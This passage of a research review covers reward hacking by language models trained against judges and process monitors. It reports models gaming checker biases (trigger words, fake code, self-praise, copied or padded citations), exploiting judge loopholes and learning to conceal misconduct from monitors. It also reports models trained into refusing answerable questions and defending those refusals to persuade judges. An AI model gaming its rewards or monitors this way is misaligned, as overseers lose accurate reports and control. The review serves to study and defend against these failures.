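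An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if it didn't, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. At its normal setting, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted so many wrong answers that the models learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance therefore made it strict enough to accept only about 35% of the untrained model's answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, this meant rejecting any answer to which the judge gave less than about a 98% probability of being right. The judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 96%.

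Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training, but only 1% of the capitals of present-day states. Before training, it had named the capital of the Roman Empire correctly in all 32 attempts. Afterward, it answered "I don't know".

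Llama could still name 94% of the refused capitals when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". Some of the loss came from strictness alone. When the researchers rejected correct answers at random, until Llama abstained about as often overall, it lost about half of the same capitals.

To isolate the effect of the twelve answers, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of its verdicts. The verdicts came from a more lenient setting, at which the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did. When the list accepted all twelve correct answers, Llama refused to give 5% of the former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers changed only those twelve verdicts to rejections, Llama refused to give 90%. With a stricter list copied from another judge, rejecting four of the twelve raised refusals from 31% to 85%.

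A developer watching the usual figures would have missed this. With the lenient list, both versions of Llama abstained on only 6% to 8% of ordinary test questions, and their answer-key rewards differed by less than three points out of 100. At the strict setting, models trained by judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, and models trained with random rejections refused 26.6. The judges had concentrated the refusals in certain categories without making the models refuse more often.

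The trained model was also more extreme than its judge. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. After training with that judge, Llama refused to answer 89% of the former-state questions and 5% of the present-day ones. Using a majority vote of five judges was no better, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. Llama no longer gave 95% of the former-state capitals after that training.

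Wrongly accepted answers did much less damage outside the training questions. A judge accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did on the training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. The model had memorised each of these answers for a single question. The form of an answer, however, did carry over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This matters for process monitors because an agent can also add citations or run another search on any question.

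A research agent might respond to false rejections differently, since it can search more instead of refusing. Yue and Vance didn't test search, and they didn't find rejections concentrated in categories among judges of open-ended requests. Still, their advice takes little work to follow. Before training, the developer has the judge score answers that the untrained model gives consistently, and counts the rejections by kind of question. After training, the developer counts refusals the same way. For a process monitor, it would make sense to count false alarms by run length too.

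They also tried training without a judge, and the results give some support to the third view. The model was rewarded for giving the answer that appeared in at least 20 of the 32 attempts it made before training, or for abstaining if no answer did. Over six combinations of model and dataset, this worked about as well on average as training with the answer key, and the model lost only 9% to 11% of the former-state capitals. In one combination it did clearly worse, because the model was often confident and wrong. The method also rewards answering from memory, so it wouldn't suit a developer who wants every answer to rest on retrieved evidence.

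### Why systematic errors do more harm than random ones

Random errors shrink the difference between good and bad runs, but they don't usually reverse it. If a checker wrongly rejects a share f of good runs and wrongly accepts a share m of bad ones, whatever the runs look like, a good run earns 1 − f on average and a bad one earns m. The difference is

1 − f − m

With both error rates at 20%, the gap in average reward between good and bad runs falls from 1 to 0.6, so training still favors good runs but the agent learns more slowly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of checkers' errors and found that random errors mostly had this effect. In one study, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training without errors. In the same study, however, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed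 when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions.

A monitor's systematic errors depend on some feature of the run, and the agent can learn to avoid or produce that feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

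The checker's overall error rate didn't predict how much it harmed training. A checker that accepted wrong answers close to the right one, whether too high or too low, made training level off. When Egashira and colleagues halved that range by accepting wrong answers on only one side of the right one, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training but produced worse results.

Systematic false rejections were less harmful than false acceptances, as long as the model could find a way around them. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy recovered after a delay. But if a checker rejects everything in one subject area, the model can't avoid the rejections and has nothing to learn from in that area.

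A monitor that gives short runs low scores would probably produce the first kind of adaptation. The agent would add searches until the monitor scored its runs well. Its accuracy would look normal, but every answer would take longer.

The average false-alarm rate can mislead, as the penalty calculation shows. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 10% of sound runs. If these errors are random, f is also 0.1 for early answers, and any penalty between 0.07 and 0.30 works. Now suppose a fifth of sound runs are short, and the monitor wrongly flags half of those and none of the long ones. The average is still 10%, but f is 0.5 for early answers and no penalty works. Once the agent stops answering early, the measured false-alarm rate drops to zero, so the monitor seems to have improved.

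Yue and Vance compared systematic false rejections with equally strict random ones. At the lenient setting, Llama lost 38% and 42% of the former-state capitals under two of the four judges, compared with 4% to 5% under random rejections. All of this evidence comes from short tasks. Gupta and Joshi found no study of how a checker's errors affect training on long agentic tasks, so applying this evidence to research agents is an extrapolation.

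### Guessing when the evidence is missing

Training without a monitor has the opposite problem, because a reward for correct answers teaches the agent not to decline questions. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) deleted the passages that stated the answers from a Wikipedia collection, then gave search agents the questions, which a sound agent would decline. Qwen2.5-7B declined 47% of them before training. After 100 steps with the Search-R1 recipe, it declined only 3% to 14% across three training runs, even though the prompt still allowed it to decline. Exact match gives 0 to both a refusal and a wrong answer, so any guess with some chance of being right gets a higher average reward than declining.

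The 47% overstates how well the untrained model recognized missing evidence. Every model tested declined only 5 to 10 points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available. Most of the early refusals therefore reflected general caution, and training removed mainly that caution.

Agents trained on outcomes also tend to stop at the first page that states an answer. When Yang and colleagues added eight reworded copies of a false claim to the collection, the published Search-R1 agent made 1.91 searches per question instead of 2.49. It switched to the false answer on about two thirds of the questions it had previously got right, even though the collection still contained the true source. A monitor that only checks whether some retrieved text supports the answer would accept these runs. Forcing the agent to search for three turns helped only moderately, and the agent still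 adopted the false answer 55.5% of the time.

The obvious remedy is to reward a wrong answer less than a refusal. If a correct answer backed by the source passage earns 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −λ, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, this threshold is about 9%, so the agent should refuse only when it has almost no idea of the answer.

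With GRPO's usual normalisation, even this small penalty led the agent to refuse 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps, because the penalty's size again cancels out in groups where no run answers correctly. When Yang and colleagues subtracted the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, they could adjust refusals gradually. Raising λ from 0 to 0.2 increased refusals on questions with missing evidence from 31.3% to 44.9%, but lowered accuracy with the evidence intact from 24.7% to 20.9%.

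The full method also discourages unsupported answers without using a judge. A correct answer earns only 0.25 if the agent never retrieved the source passage, so the chance of being correct that makes answering worthwhile rises from 9% to 29%. The agent also earns a bonus for retrieving the right passages. The bonus is the same whether it then answers or declines, so it encourages research without favoring either choice.

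After this training, which began with example runs that searched past the false copies, Qwen2.5-7B adopted the false answer 29% of the time. It declined to answer 37.6% of questions with missing evidence and 27.8% of those with the evidence intact. Llama-3.1-8B distinguished the two cases better, declining 52.5% and 25.0%, though this result comes from a single training run. Removing either the retrieval bonus or the lower reward for unsupported answers made little difference to most of these results. The example runs and the penalty for wrong answers mattered more. The method also depends on training questions whose source passage the developer already knows.

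## Whether the verdict survives training against it

Researchers usually measure a monitor's accuracy on runs by agents that weren't rewarded for its verdicts. Once the verdict counts towards the reward, the agent produces more of whatever the monitor scores highly, including kinds of run that were too rare to affect the measured accuracy. The monitor can then start to fail even though it hasn't changed.

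Most of the direct evidence comes from models that write a single answer to a prompt. In the experiment closest to a research agent, the researchers kept the searches fixed and trained only the final answer.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

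J = r + B + ε

Here r is the true quality of the answer, B is the judge's bias and ε is random noise. The bias depends on features that don't make the answer better, such as a flattering tone. Reward hacking occurs when the average of B rises while the average of r stays flat or falls.

Training affects the three parts differently. Roughly speaking, each update makes a feature x more common in proportion to how strongly it goes together with the score:

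Cov(x, J) = Cov(x, r) + Cov(x, B) + Cov(x, ε)

The last term, noise, averages out to zero because it doesn't depend on anything the agent does, so random errors mostly slow learning. The other two terms, real quality and bias, both affect what the agent learns, and the update doesn't distinguish between them. Once real improvement gets difficult, exploiting the bias is often the easiest remaining way to raise the score.

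GRPO makes this worse when all the runs in a group are equally good. Suppose five runs answer correctly from sound evidence, and the monitor adds 0.1 to the two that have extra citations. Those two get an advantage of +1.22 and the other three get −0.82. A bias of 0.01 would produce the same advantages, as with small grades and penalties.

An accuracy test before training can easily miss such a bias. If 2% of ordinary runs have extra citations, a monitor that is wrong about all of them loses only two percentage points of accuracy. Training can then lead to extra citations in almost every run.

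The coding experiments by Wong and colleagues support this distinction between bias and noise. The researchers simulated monitors that made random errors and were right 70% or 90% of the time. These monitors suppressed cheating at least as well as a real probe and a real language-model judge whose accuracy was the same or higher. Wong and colleagues also cite evidence that training against a monitor of written reasoning can teach a model to conceal its misconduct, which is another reason to base the verdict on the log and not on the agent's own account.

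### Which biases an agent finds first

Wang and colleagues planted a bias in the reward to see when an agent starts to exploit it. One judge scored each answer against a list of criteria, and another checked only whether the answer had a chosen feature. The reward was the first judge's score, plus 0.5 if the feature was present. They trained Qwen3-4B on single answers, using either health questions or prompts with detailed instructions. Each training run had one planted bias.

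Six of the eight combinations led to reward hacking. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare for the model to discover. The table shows when hacking began and an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps. The ratio is the odds that a successful answer had the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did.

| Prompts | What the judge favored | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
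|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Praise of the answer within the answer | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | A particular layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Praise of the answer within the answer | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |

On both sets of prompts, hacking began sooner when the odds ratio was higher. The reward for quality also increases features that often accompany good answers, and it holds back those that accompany bad ones. There were only six training runs, but the pattern is worrying for process monitors because a monitor is likely to be biased towards extra searches, citations or explanation, and careful research often has all of these.

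Once the model found a bias, it exploited it faster if the favored feature was easier to produce. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the favored words in every trial, but the favored layout in only 66%. The layout also spread slowly during training. Its share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Extra searches and citations are easy to produce, so a model would probably exploit a bias towards either quickly.

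The bias towards self-praise took longest to find and did the most harm. Training without a planted bias raised the score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, but with this bias the score fell to 36.1. With the other two biases it rose slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2, so a developer who compared the model only with its earlier version would have seen an improvement.

### Predicting the first loophole

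*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies flaws that judges already have. The judges compare answers to mathematics problems with a reference, and some accept answers with no content, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim to be correct. These judges assess answers, but the reasoning also applies to a process monitor.

An agent can learn to use a loophole only if it sometimes tries it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculate each loophole's exposure:

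exposure = N × p × m

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share that use the loophole, and m is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 4% of them and works 60% of the time earns about 6 rewards per step. A trick that works 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% earns about 0.7. The agent will probably exploit the first one sooner, although the second is more likely to fool the judge.

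The small Qwen model the researchers trained almost never gave empty answers (19 in about 175,000 responses), so they first fine-tuned it on a mixture in which 14 kinds of empty answer replaced about a quarter of the examples. They then did 36 training runs with seven judges, and the model exploited a loophole in 12 of them. In all 12, the loophole it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted that loophole in 6 of the 12 runs, and the model's own habits alone did so in 2. Predictions recorded in advance were also correct in six further runs, in which only 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples were empty answers.

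A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the agent would exploit it during training. The agent exploited a 97.9% accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems. The model that judge was developed from was only 93.3% accurate, but the agent exploited it in just one of three runs.

No exploitation occurred on easy problems. On hard ones, the vulnerable judges accepted only about a fifth of the responses, so an accepted trick received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have on an easy problem.

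Without the fine-tuning on empty answers, the model exploited nothing in 300 steps. But research agents already guess from memory without such fine-tuning. Suppose that 20% of runs are guesses, 40% of guesses are right, and the monitor misses 10% of guesses. With an answer gate, 0.8% of all runs earn an undeserved reward for guessing. If 0.5% of runs copy from a leaked answer page and the monitor misses 90% of them, only 0.45% of all runs earn an undeserved reward for copying. Guessing would be the greater danger even though the monitor is much better at catching it.

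### A reference judge with the same weakness

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stronger judge would solve the problem. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some gave a score immediately, while others had learned from the reference judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then used each judge to train three small models on open-ended requests, for up to 1,200 steps.

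The models trained by judges without reasoning mostly reached the maximum score from their own judge, but their scores from the reference judge eventually fell. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting away from the original model did not prevent it either, nor did written criteria from the reference judge.

With the reasoning judges, both scores rose. But when the researchers read 100 outputs from one of the best-scoring models, they found that it consistently declined the request and added text meant to persuade the judge that declining was correct. GPT-OSS-120B still gave such outputs high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this strategy. On a public creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this 8-billion-parameter model's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

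The judges' agreement with the reference before training did not predict whether models trained on them would fail. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. An 8-billion-parameter judge that learned to reason without seeing the reference judge's reasoning scored 86.0, and models trained on it failed in the same way as those trained on the judges without reasoning.

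The successful judges had probably inherited the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a model trained to score well with one also scored well with the other. GPT-4.1 wasn't part of the training, but it also comes from OpenAI. These results show that a judge kept out of training can share the weakness that training exploits, but not that every such judge would.

### Copying and padding the evidence

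A monitor that tests research for evidence can favor agents that simply copy the evidence. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained models to answer questions from supplied passages, rewarding them with word-matching measures that take little compute and approximate the qualities that language-model judges score. The models learned to copy the passages, which such a judge would rate as highly faithful.

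A common fix, penalizing bad formatting with a penalty that levels off, made the copying worse. In a controlled comparison over six matched seeds, training with this penalty led to a copy rate of 0.99, against 0.27 with text cleaning alone. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, models trained with the pipeline's own trainer averaged an accuracy of 0.21, compared with 0.51 for the original model. The loss occurred where copied text replaced the answer, not where a model stated its answer first and copied afterwards.

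The automatic scores also missed some of the damage. A widely used measure of faithfulness returned no score for 28% to 41% of answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% for the original model. The average left these answers out, so a developer who looked only at that number would not have seen them.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports a similar failure in longer answers written from retrieved text. The reward for supported sentences rose from 87.1 to 98.9, while exact match fell from 45.5 to 27.6 and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. When the researchers penalised copying, the model wrote more empty sentences and declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

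These models lost accuracy, which a reference answer can reveal. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) studied a case in which the decision stayed right and only the reasons got worse. The model explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request, citing the features that settled the decision. There are 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out the correct reasons exactly. The researchers could therefore measure r directly while training the model on a flawed reward.

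One flawed reward depended only on whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, which is close to the definition of a justified answer. The reward reached 0.940, but the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The two models trained this way cited 7.5 and 8.6 of the ten features on average, and in one case eight where three would have been enough. Citing nearly everything almost guarantees that the evidence is sufficient. The explanations did not become unusually long, so a limit on length would not have caught this.

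Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871, so process rewards can work well when they measure the right thing. The exact reward also counted how many of the cited features were relevant. A monitor of research needs the same check, since an agent graded only on sufficiency can raise its score by citing every page it opened. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, the flawed reward did worse than the exact one every time, though the size of the damage varied a lot.

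### Training a search agent's answers

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a process monitor on a research agent. It examines 256 runs by Tencent's search assistant whose final answers had all passed a check. In a third of them, the assistant cited several pages that traced back to a single source.

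Their monitor makes up to six checks and stops at the first failure. It asks whether the answer cites a relevant document, whether at least two documents support it, and whether those documents are independent. The later checks concern how the answer combines the evidence and deals with conflicts. The label is the number of the failed check, or 7 if the answer passes them all. The reward is

R = (label − 1)/6

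Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on this reward alone for 200 steps. They fixed the question, the search and the retrieved documents, so the model could change only its answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro then applied the same six checks to answers the model gave to 512 questions before and after training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average label | 2.83 | 4.19 |
| Failed the first check, for a relevant citation | 36% | 4% |
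| Passed the check for independent sources | 31% | 62% |
| Passed every check | 5% | 10% |

The share of citations that passed the independence check doubled, so the model learned more than just to add citations. Training on a less accurate version of the monitor also improved the answers, but the share with labels of 5 or more was about ten points lower than with the more accurate version. In this case, the monitor that was more accurate before training was also the better one to train on.

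Zhao and colleagues included a check for inflated scores. If all the supporting documents go back to one source, no truthful answer can get a label above 3, a limit they call the honest ceiling. If an answer scores above it, either the judge made a mistake or the agent learned to present copies as independent sources.

The result is encouraging but doesn't show whether the monitor would survive longer training. Gemini used the same criteria as the monitor and seems to have screened the examples the monitor learned from, so the two may share errors. Training also lasted only 200 steps. In the planted-bias experiment, hacking began after step 300 in three of six cases, and the models trained on reasoning judges improved only slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000. Steps aren't equivalent across experiments, but longer training gives an agent more chances to find a weakness. The reward didn't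 depend on whether the answer was correct, so the gain in grounding isn't evidence of greater accuracy.

### How well the defences hold up

An answer gate would have stopped much of the worst behavior. Under the gate, a refusal gets no reward when the question has a known answer, and neither does copied text that omits the answer. Research agents usually train on questions with reference answers, so adding the gate would take little extra work.

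A gate that requires a correct answer protects the answer better than it protects the monitor's grade. Arunkumar and colleagues found that when they rewarded the decision alone, their model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps, because every response in the group already had the right decision. A gate would have let all those responses through, and only a flawed monitor's grade would have separated them. The monitor's bias therefore matters most on questions the agent can already answer.

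Giving the monitor less influence may help too. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) used a checker as a reward for biomedical question answering with search. When the checker gave a strong signal, the model first gave extremely short answers, then avoided search, and finally produced broken language. A checker with a moderate signal trained a better model. But the same checker could give a moderate signal for one model and a strong one for another, so a developer can't choose a safe strength by looking at the checker alone.

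A second judge outside training is useful if its errors differ from the monitor's. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. Such a panel is a better safeguard than a reference judge whose reasoning the monitor has imitated, but it still can't correct a bad criterion. The paper also describes cases in which even strong judges with a list of criteria prefer answers that judges without the list rate worse overall. The second judge should therefore sometimes assess runs without seeing the monitor's criteria. If a developer repeatedly uses the second judge's score to choose between versions of the agent, they also start to select for that judge's biases.

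Regular updates, like those the Qwen team makes to its list of shortcuts, can leave the next loophole open. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one loophole blocked in each. In two, they blocked the loophole the judge accepted most often, but the agent had exploited a different one in the original run and did so again. In the other two, they blocked the loophole the agent had exploited first, and it moved to another after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

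Updating can still help. In the main experiment, no loophole that started with fewer than about 1.9 rewards per step became common within 300 steps. If updates push every loophole below such a level, training may finish before the agent exploits any of them. The developer should start with the loophole that has the highest exposure and measure again during training, because the agent's behavior changes. Sometimes a loophole that was too rare to matter at the start later replaced the first one.

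Another option is to change the reward over time. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared a fixed reward for citing authentic statutes with one that changed on a schedule. The model trained with the fixed reward scored higher on the citation check but did worse on the legal task. Scale Labs reported in September 2026 that a one-line change it calls rubric dropout reduces gaming and adds almost no overhead.

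An audit against known answers gives the developer a warning before training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote test explanations of known quality and measured how often each reward scored the worse of two explanations higher. The reward for sufficiency did so 20.8% of the time and a reward with heavy random noise 30.8%, yet the noise only weakened learning. The developer therefore also has to use the audit to check whether the reward tends to overrate bad explanations, and consider whether the agent could learn to produce them.

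A developer could test a research monitor by adding irrelevant citations to a sound run, or replacing its evidence with a confident guess, and then checking whether the original or the altered version scores higher. Multiplying the monitor's error rate on each type of alteration by how often the agent behaves that way would show which error to fix first.

The honest ceiling could let the developer repeat this kind of audit during training. If the developer removes every page that supports the answer, as Yang and colleagues did in *EchoSpec*, the retrieved evidence cannot justify any answer, so every answer the monitor accepts as justified is a missed shortcut. The developer can count these at every stage without another judge, and a rising count would show that the agent is learning to get past the monitor.

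Stopping early works only if the developer notices when hacking starts. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs and compares early answers with later ones. The best version of the agent found the onset in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps, even though it did not see the separate quality and bias scores. Most of the error came from the layout bias, which spread gradually. Two simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The test covered only one planted bias at a time, but real judges have several.

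A developer can also use a falling reference score to decide when to stop training, which would have worked with the judges that didn't reason. But with the reasoning judges, the reference score kept rising while the model learned to refuse. Reading a few of the highest-scoring answers would have revealed the problem.
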